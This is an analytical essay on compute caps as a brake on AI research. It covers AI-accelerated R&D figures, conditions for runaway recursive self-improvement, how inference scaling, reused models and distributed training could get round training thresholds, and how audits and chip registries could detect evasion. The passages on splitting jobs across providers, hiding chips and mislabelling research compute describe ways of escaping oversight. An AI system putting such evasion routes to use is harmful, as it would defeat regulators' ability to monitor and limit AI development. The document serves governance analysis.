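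The result surprised people who follow the field closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

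If overall progress doubled, AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on methods. Since training compute didn't speed up, methods must have improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses 2 to 3.
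2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, which fits the last figure. Self-reports are weak evidence, though, and other published measures vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic had earlier suggested a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt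 took this to mean that the AI would be as valuable to the company as having employees who worked four times as fast, and thought a gain of that size very unlikely at the time.

Cotra's figures are also hard to reconcile with strong complementarity. At σ = 0.5, with Greenblatt's weights and research compute growing as it had before, unlimited labour could speed up the search for methods only 2.2-fold (1 divided by 0.45), so a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 would be out of reach. Either σ is above 0.5, or Anthropic's researchers received considerably more compute.

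Tadepalli's reply to METR relies on the second explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute. If AI makes researchers x times as productive, the best response under Greenblatt's formula is to give them x times as much research compute. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of x^0.55 × x^0.45 = x. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Splitting METR's 80 percent in the same proportion attributes 44 points to AI labour and 36 to research compute.

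Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives. But Anthropic may have found it hard to add chips that quickly, since it would have had to rent them in a tight market or take them from paying customers. If it added fewer than Tadepalli infers, AI labour explains more of the acceleration. METR found no obvious barrier to further acceleration, which is compatible with either explanation. Research compute isn't a bottleneck for a company that can buy more of it, unless someone imposes a limit.

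What would have happened without the extra chips matters more for a cap than how credit is divided. Suppose AI had made researchers three times as productive. With three times the research compute, software progress would have sped up threefold. If research compute had kept growing at its old rate, the speedup would have been about 1.8-fold. In this example, a cap on research compute would have removed much but not all of the acceleration, and a cap on training compute would have removed none.

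How much further AI could advance research with a fixed stock of chips depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu write the growth of the algorithmic gain A as A^φ times research effort raised to the power λ. φ shows how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and λ is below 1 if researchers working side by side make each other less productive. If AI can do everything a researcher does, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. This loop accelerates without limit under the following conditions.

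| Elasticity | Condition for runaway progress with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

With illustrative values of φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the sum is 1.2 if σ is above 1, and progress runs away. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.45, the sum is 0.84 and progress slows down. If σ is below 1, runaway progress would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would already have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

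A cap on total compute could therefore hold against AI researchers indefinitely if σ is below 1, but might fail quickly if σ is well above 1. The second case is the strongest version of the critics' argument, and it applies to research caps too. A research-compute cap would still reduce the number of AI researchers initially, because their inference counts against it, but each efficiency improvement would let the same chips run more of them.

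OpenAI's record of pretraining loss doesn't help distinguish between these cases. Cotra and Denain calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. If gw's hypothesis is right, OpenAI began to apply more compute and its unused research at about that time, and its AI models had also become much better research assistants, so it's impossible to tell from the curve how much each contributed.

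### An experiment that could settle it

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that experts disagree sharply about whether a shortage of compute would block the feedback loop, and calls for experiments to settle the question. Past spending is weak evidence because companies changed their labour, compute and model sizes together, so an experiment would have to vary them separately.

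METR has tried half of such a design, varying only the quality of the AI assistance. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud asked all participants to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them to one of two AI models. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one short task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

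A fuller experiment would also vary compute. It could divide researchers into four groups, combining strong or weak AI assistance with a full compute budget or a fifth of it. If the stronger assistance is worth four times as much labour, the predictions under the weights in Greenblatt's formula differ enough to test.

| σ | Gain from better AI with the full budget | Gain from better AI with a fifth of the budget |
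|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 2.1-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |

If AI assistance helped teams with little compute more than it helped other teams, compute and labour would be substitutes, and a cap on research compute would become less effective as AI improved. If it helped them much less, compute and labour would be complements, and the cap would become more effective as AI took over the work.

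Any such experiment would have to judge teams by whether their methods still worked in a much larger model, because a gain in a small one may disappear at scale. A fifth group could have the full research budget but a low limit on the size of any single run, which would test a training-compute cap directly. The task should also last for months, because people use up the easy improvements in eight hours and a cap would have to slow the hard ones.

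A leading company has enough chips to run this experiment. Twenty teams with 1,000 H100s each and twenty with 200 would use 24,000 chips, or about 1.4 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It would be harder to keep the teams with little compute from learning what the others had found, and any leaks would make the shortage look less harmful than it was. Companies could instead examine their own records, since managers already give some projects far more compute than others. But managers tend to favor the projects they expect to succeed, so comparing projects in those records would overstate the value of compute unless an analyst could correct for the managers' judgement.

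## Whether post-training and inference escape a limit on training

The size of a training run doesn't fully determine what a model can do. After the first large run on text, a company can continue training the model with reinforcement learning, spend more compute on each answer, have many copies work together, or build on older models. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), when reasoning models were new, that the growth of inference could make training thresholds unworkable as a way to govern AI. How far his argument holds depends on which compute a ceiling counts and how much capability the uncounted compute can add.

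### Reinforcement learning

Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into inference, as the model generates attempts at tasks, but those attempts are used to change its weights. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked American order apply to all the compute used to train a model. On that reading, reinforcement learning counts toward the thresholds, and a company at the ceiling could do more of it only by doing less pretraining.

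At first, scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord supposes that OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, which would have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point.

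Reinforcement learning also uses compute inefficiently. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, and that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take about a millionfold increase. At that rate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as slightly more than doubling its pretraining.

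Suppose a ceiling counted only pretraining, and a company initially used 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Raising that to 10^28 FLOP, about half of what the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform in a year, would improve its model as much as a tenfold larger pretraining run. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP on all training would prevent this increase.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the data behind these estimates are thin and that companies have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also says that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Ord accepts that more gains are coming, but in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards, partly because reinforcement learning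 works only for skills that a grader can check.

Companies can also combine inference and training in a loop, as DeepMind did to teach AlphaGo Zero the board game Go. A network suggested moves, a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's moves. The improved network then guided a stronger search. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it stopped improving. Its rating was then 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, and 3,055 without it, roughly the level of a human professional.

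Ord thinks a similar loop is possible for language models but might plateau quickly. The inference inside such a loop is part of training, so a ceiling on all training compute should count it. Regulators would have to say so, because a company could describe the same work as an older model writing data for a newer one.

### More compute for each answer

Inference scaling can be sequential, using a longer chain of reasoning, or parallel, making many attempts and keeping the best or most common answer. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. This helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer, so the method suits mathematics and programming better than essay writing.

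*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives a mathematical account of an earlier experimental finding that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about as much accuracy as the one before. None of this compute counts towards a training ceiling. Ansari found that the European, American and British rules or drafts do not address inference.

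### Many copies working together

Copies working together can share discoveries, unlike copies working separately. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave AI agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, a team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working alone. Four agents working together also wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy. The best human program was 2,461 bytes, and the best from four separate agents was 3,160. Separate agents sometimes did better when compute was short or progress was hard to measure.

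Park and colleagues compared a team with separate agents, but a team is less efficient than one agent that works for longer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes Ord's finding that using ten times as many agents is worth only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. A group of four needed about twice the total tokens to match one agent, but could finish in half the time. If a thousandfold increase in inference is worth a hundredfold increase in training, a hundred agents would be worth about four to nine times the training compute. A training ceiling would not cover any of this gain, but the gain is far short of a hundredfold.

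### Reusing earlier models

Ansari notes that, besides fine-tuning a smaller model, a developer can get under a threshold by reusing parts of other models, or by enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, expands it, and spends another 9 × 10^25. Both runs comply with a ceiling of 10^26 if the count restarts, but if it includes the first run, the total is 1.8 × 10^26 and the second run is illegal. The company could add up its own runs from its records, but a developer who starts from a downloaded model may not know how much compute went into it. Distillation creates the same gap and matters most for rivals.

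### Ord's argument against training thresholds

A threshold is meant to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the many that aren't. Ord's objection is that a model on the safe side of the line can move across it without any further training. Ord offers a rule of thumb for adding the two kinds of compute, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = pretraining + 0.7 × inference

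A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times its normal inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. This estimate is rough, because the underlying studies found that ten times the inference is worth about three to ten times the pretraining. Ord also thought that OpenAI's deep research tool might already outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP while staying below that threshold.

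Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not easily solve the problem, because the total would depend on how someone uses a model, and the law would have to regulate uses instead of models. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. That would cover more of these models but would make the rule more complicated.

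Making up for a training cap with inference takes a lot of compute. Ord cites two studies in which roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute substitutes for 100 times as much training compute. A company limited to 10^25 FLOP of training might want the performance of a 10^27 model. In Ord's rough figures, a model at the cap has 10^12 parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, which takes about 10^15 FLOP. To match the 10^27 model, it would have to use a million tokens and 10^18 FLOP per answer, or about 42 minutes on an H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed.

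The forbidden model would also have needed more compute to run. Developers usually increase parameters and data together, so 100 times the training compute means about ten times the parameters. The forbidden model's ordinary answers would take 10^16 FLOP, so the company under the cap uses 100 times as much compute for an answer of the same quality. But it avoids a training run of 10^27 FLOP, which is as much compute as about a billion heavy answers take.

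Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that people now send AI models billions of queries a day. OpenAI's entire stock of chips at the end of 2025 could have produced only about 59 million of these heavy answers a day, so no company could run a mass-market product this way. But a research team that needs a million such answers would use 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what the cap allows for a training run. The workaround is therefore most practical for the company's own most valuable work, including AI research.

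### Where the gains level off

This assumes the model can use the extra compute. Ord noted in 2025 that many techniques for scaling inference reach a plateau, beyond which more compute adds nothing. He added that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference might waste most of it. Raising the plateau took researchers substantial time, but they were making rapid progress, and OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model without its performance levelling off.

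*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) relates the plateau to the skill of the underlying model. If the model is too weak for a task, more attempts mostly repeat the same failures. If it already solves most problems of a given kind, more attempts add little. Extra inference helps most when the model can find a correct line of reasoning but doesn't do so reliably. A ceiling well below today's training runs would leave more tasks out of the model's reach, and the exchange rate of 1,000 to 100 would not apply to those tasks.

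Training can also set the plateau directly. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 gained from extra inference compute only up to the largest amount they had used per task in training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning would gain nothing from a million. A training ceiling would then limit inference too, because long training attempts use a lot of compute. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, a company could run at most ten million attempts of 10^18 FLOP, or 100,000 of 10^20, even if it used no compute for pretraining.

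That indirect limit is weakening. Tillman thinks that within the past year companies have begun to train models that keep improving when they use far more compute per task than they did in training, though perhaps only in some fields. Such improvement should be easiest where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics and hacking. Tillman expects larger teams of agents and better management of long contexts to extend the gains.

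Tests in 2026 show that using more compute at inference improves results considerably, but each further gain takes more of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every doubling of the token budget on hacking tasks raised the success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling added five percentage points, another 20 points would take 16 times as many tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that AISI tested models on seven benchmarks with different compute budgets. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, and newer models gained more from them than older ones.

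Longer tasks also need more tokens simply because they involve more work. AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent needed for each of 289 software and hacking tasks, and the number rose with the time a person would take. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this shouldn't count as inference scaling, since a person also charges more for a longer job. The post attributes a gain to inference scaling only if the AI's cost rises as a share of what a person would cost.

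By that measure, inference explains less of recent progress than Ord suspected. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asked whether agents were handling longer tasks only at a higher cost per hour of human work. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, a LessWrong post, finds that the cost of AI relative to human labor had not risen across successive frontier models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months.

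Most of the progress came from better models rather than heavier spending on each task, so a limit that held back better models would prevent much of this kind of progress. But if companies haven't yet raised spending per task much, they could still do so after a cap takes effect.

### How much compute goes into final runs

A company's final training runs use only part of its research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that share for Epoch AI, counting both pretraining and post-training. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the compute behind each company's released models, converted it into dollars using assumed chip prices and speeds, and compared the result with the disclosed spending. They also included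 an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

The last column below shows how much other research spending would rise if a cap banned all final runs and the company spent all of the savings on other research.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs | Possible rise in other research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 11% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 14% |
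| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 29% |

Critics of caps can point out that a limit on single runs leaves about 77 to 90 percent of research spending alone.

The same figures also weaken the claim that a cap would shift a large amount of money into hidden research. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, an 11 percent increase in research compute would speed up OpenAI's progress by less than 5 percent, and a 29 percent increase would speed up MiniMax's by only about 12 percent.

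A limit low enough to bind would affect more than the small share of spending that the table lists for final runs. A company may need the last 10 percent of its spending to turn years of experiments into a model it can sell, and the limit would also block any large run it made for research but never released.

Denain and Wu measured spending, not operations. Experiments often leave chips idle between jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the money. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model whose compute they could only estimate roughly. Without the company's video models, the share would be at least 12 percent. The estimates cover only three companies, too few to show how the share changes as a company grows or approaches the frontier, and the data end in 2025.

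### What heavy inference would cost under a cap on chips

Defenders of compute limits can reply that inference still runs on chips. Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, running it that way may be practical only on big clusters that a government already monitors. A cap on a company's total chips would cover inference too, so no one would have to distinguish it from training.

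How well this reply works depends on how many heavy answers someone needs. In the worked example, a hundred H100s could produce about 3,500 a day, which is too few to serve the public but might be enough for a small group with one dangerous project. A million a day would take about 29,000 H100s, a large cluster by most standards but less than 2 percent of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. A cap on total chips would therefore have to be far below the leading companies' present holdings to make them give up this kind of work. Ord points out that inference is also easier than training to spread over many sites. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips everywhere, not only in the largest data centres.

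Cost per use is a more dependable limit. At the chip rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 an hour, a compute-heavy answer would cost one to two dollars, while an ordinary one costs a fraction of a cent. An engineer would pay that to fix a difficult bug, but a company couldn't offer such answers to millions of free users. Ord adds that the first AI systems to match people might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread through the economy.

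A company that reached the forbidden model's level through inference alone would also have fewer AI workers for its own research. In the example, the forbidden model could produce 100 times as many answers of the same quality on the same chips, so the company would have the equivalent of one-hundredth as many AI researchers. Those researchers would have to share chips with its experiments.

Epoch AI replies to Ord, however, that the cost of reaching any given capability drops quickly, so the burden may not last. If the price fell tenfold in a year, the two-dollar answer would cost 20 cents, and a fixed stock of chips could produce ten times as many answers. A cap on chips would then restrict heavy inference less each year, just as a fixed ceiling on training restricts capability less as algorithms improve.

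## Whether outsiders could still see the competition

Critics say that capping training compute moves competition to places where officials can't observe it. How much would be lost depends on what outsiders can observe now, and the companies already tell them little. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey of the field, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of the most resource-intensive models.

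### What outsiders can see without a cap

Outsiders can still estimate how much compute a developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates for five of the largest developers, covering both the chips they own and those they rent. But each total combines compute for research, training and inference.

Company accounts add some detail. Anthropic filed its first largely audited accounts in October 2026, before its share sale. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the company's compute costs rose 77 percent from the second quarter to the third, partly because it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at well above its long-term contract prices. A company that suddenly needs many more chips will therefore struggle to hide the expense. However, Anthropic didn't report how many tokens its models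 processed for customers, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require such figures, with common definitions, as they already do for oil and gas producers.

METR learned far more by examining Anthropic's internal data, but it could publish only part of what it found. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

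Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information either. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

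Access to private data doesn't remove all doubt. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain what it showed overall. Still, METR used private data to judge for itself whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which nobody could have done from public information.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their compute. It has also begun to publish its own measurements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports two of the first, that in the week of 13 to 20 July safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research compute and research driven by AI took about 12 percent. These are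 one company's estimates for a single week, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures from inside the company.

### Algorithm research

Algorithm research is the hardest kind of work to observe, because some of it needs few chips. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations covered in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. A power meter or a satellite can't reveal an experiment that small in a company with more than a million chips. An auditor with access to the company's job records could find it, but would have to understand the code to know whether it mattered.

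Larger experiments are easier to notice. They take up chips that the company could otherwise rent out or use for customers, so they appear in its records and costs.

Outsiders can also infer that a company has found better methods by comparing a released model's capabilities with estimates of its training compute. They can do this only after the release, which may be months after the company's researchers found the methods. It also requires good measurements of capability, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Without knowing how much better a new model is, testers can't tell how much of the improvement came from its methods.

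### Inference

Inference leaves better records. Cloud providers already log each customer's hardware, chip-hours, network connections and power use for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use today. An auditor could compare a provider's records with an AI company's independent records of its own use. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, so they miss chips that a company runs in its own buildings. Anthropic is moving partly toward that arrangement, with $161 billion in five-year equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom. Auditors would then have to rely more on delivery records.

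The chips could provide another check. An H100 already has counters for its operations, memory traffic and power use. Ansari considers them weak evidence against a company that wants to cheat, because they were designed for finding faults and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Dedicated, tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

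Even a perfect meter would count operations but not show what they were for. To tell research from customer use, an auditor needs to know who asked for each answer and what was done with it.

Some researchers would avoid this by verifying only that chips run permitted models and don't train new ones. Inspectors could recompute a random sample of a company's declared answers and check that they match. The company could also supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation ran as declared without revealing its contents. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports this work but warns against putting most of the effort into it. Checking that training stays within an agreed number of operations is arguably harder, but it would let training below the cap continue. Inspectors who could recognise only inference would have to ban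 training altogether.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer might try to avoid a limit by splitting one large job into pieces that each look permissible. Seferis and Fist examined several forms of this in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, using realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can see, and concluded that providers could probably detect it. Their case is strongest when one provider hosts all the pieces. Ansari notes that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when a job runs across several providers, and that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to mislead it.

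Providers would therefore have to share information. Ansari describes a proposal under which they would verify their customers' identities, add up each customer's chip-hours, and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. They would not need to read the customer's data or code. Executive Order 14110 set a precedent for part of this by requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

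Training spread across many privately owned sites in several countries is harder to detect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* combines several detection methods, including inspections that the United States or China could demand at a suspicious site. Evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others, since the sites must exchange data to train a single model. MIRI concludes that a developer would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. However, MIRI is defending an agreement it proposed, and its conclusion assumes that both governments would let the inspectors in.

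A chip registry would narrow the search, because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. But the registry would have to be very complete. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a registry missed 1 percent of them, those 171,000 could in principle perform 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days, though in practice they would belong to many owners and would work less efficiently over ordinary network links. The registry would also have to cover far more than the AI companies, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Barnett expects smuggled chips and chips in military data centres to be the hardest to account for.

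For a large American company under an American cap, secret training elsewhere would be an expensive and risky crime that many employees would have to know about. Distributed training is a more serious concern under an international agreement, where a government might help hide it.

### Staff

People leave public traces when they publish, apply for patents or change jobs. Stanford HAI tracks authors and inventors between countries, and reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. If a cap drove many researchers abroad, these data should eventually show it. They would miss researchers who worked remotely for a foreign company, and reveal little about those who had stopped publishing.

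Barnett's proposal to interview researchers would give inspectors more information, but it would work less well for secret government programmes. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its classified laboratories too. Rivals may then suspect a programme that doesn't exist, and the state could not easily prove them wrong.

Tracking staff will become less useful as AI takes over more of the research, because AI agents have no job titles or travel records. Unlike employees, who can think about a new method at home, agents can't work without the company's compute, so its compute records will cover more of the research labour than they do now. Anthropic's figure of 12 percent for AI-driven research is an early measurement of this kind.

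### How a verified compute disclosure works

Most of the work that a training cap does not restrict therefore still runs on chips, which auditors can count. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by a group of scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or could verify soon. Allocation is harder to verify than amount, and verified compute disclosures are meant to establish it. Larsen and Dean describe the procedure in four steps.

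1. The company logs every job its chips run. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. A research job also needs its code and datasets, and links to any agents or further jobs it started. For inference, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will feed into training. It includes a transcript unless the customer's terms forbid the company to keep one.
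2. The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job as capabilities research or other work. AI classifiers and human reviewers share this task. The company then estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare and newly installed machines.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. The report explains the method and the conversion between chips, lists discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimates the error. It also describes about 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
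4. An outside auditor checks the report.

The random sample could be a strong check. If 10 percent of the compute that a company labels as something else is really capabilities research, a sample of 30 will include at least one mislabelled project 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent is mislabelled, the chance is 45 percent for one report but 97 percent over six reports, or about three months. These figures assume that someone would recognise a mislabelled project from its description. The auditor is much better placed to do so than the public, because the auditor can look at the code.

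Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry legal risk. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and later move them into financial reports or make them a direct legal duty. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be held liable for errors.

Lifland explains that the auditor has to establish that the company is doing what it claims with the compute the auditor can see, and that the company has no other compute. Job logs help mainly with the first, while cloud bills, chip deliveries and electricity records help with the second. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI, including rules about which models a company may use for research, requires establishing both.

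The rules for counting compute matter as much as the records. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws that depend on compute. They want standards that give companies fewer chances to manipulate the count, apply consistently across companies and countries, and do not discourage work that reduces risk. The last aim is difficult here because a broad definition of capabilities research will count some safety work toward the cap, while a narrow one will leave some capabilities research uncounted.

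### How much error an audit would leave

A company that publishes its compute shares voluntarily has limited reason to cheat. A binding limit would put it under much more pressure, and Larsen and Dean don't expect their basic procedure to withstand that. Managers might classify doubtful projects generously or use unrecorded compute, sometimes without intending to deceive anyone. Executives could also lie, or a group of employees could cheat without their knowledge. Larsen and Dean estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat.

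Whether 6 percent is good enough depends on what the law limits. If the figure means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research, the cap that Larsen and Dean propose, might actually be using 21 percent. That is 40 percent more research compute than the law allows, and under Greenblatt's formula it would speed up software progress by about 16 percent if labour stayed the same. But 21 percent is still only a third of the 64 percent that their example company uses without a cap, so most of the slowdown would remain.

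The same error would be much more serious for a ceiling on single training runs. Six percent of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month if they all worked together. A regulator could not rule out such a run from the published compute shares alone, and would need to know where the chips were and how they were connected.

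Governments that distrust each other would need even stronger evidence. David (in Somerville) (2026), a non-expert who surveyed the subject in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Barnett likewise treats switching off chips in front of a rival state's inspectors as a last resort, because it would end the economic benefits of the models people already use.

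### What happens when rivals learn late

Poor visibility also affects whether companies will restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, somewhere between the two. While the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until then, a company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises:

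profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), with α greater than β

If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both advance only as fast as safety research, profits grow at g × (α − β), but the companies avoid the risk. When the risk stays constant for as long as they are ahead of safety research, advancing slowly together is the better choice for both if:

yearly risk of disaster > (1 − g) × (α − β)

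Suppose racing would raise profits by about 10 percent a year and safety research proceeds at half the speed of racing. Both companies are then better off holding back together if the risk exceeds about 5 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by departing from it alone. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium, and at intermediate risk the companies could settle into either.

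These results assume that each company can see the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys the model. A company that breaks the pattern can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating becomes more attractive and restraint harder to sustain. With a delay of six months and the same value of g, the cheating company gains the equivalent of three months of racing. With a delay of two weeks, it would gain the equivalent of one week.

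Compute disclosures every two weeks might shorten the delay in this way, but imperfectly, because a rival would learn that research compute had increased but not what the research had achieved. The model also makes restraint easier than it would be in practice, because in it both companies know exactly how far safety research has progressed. Its result about delay is more robust, and suggests that the kind of secrecy companies already practise makes voluntary restraint harder with or without a cap.

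### A cap that makes the competition easier to see

Defenders can therefore argue that a cap would make the competition easier to see. A government that enforced a cap through a chip registry and audited disclosures would know which companies held the chips and roughly what share went to research. Nobody outside the companies has that information today. Larsen and Dean argue that competitors and the public could then trust a company that says it is slowing down. The published research shares would also reveal much less about a company's methods than the evidence Anthropic redacted, so companies would have less commercial reason to withhold them.

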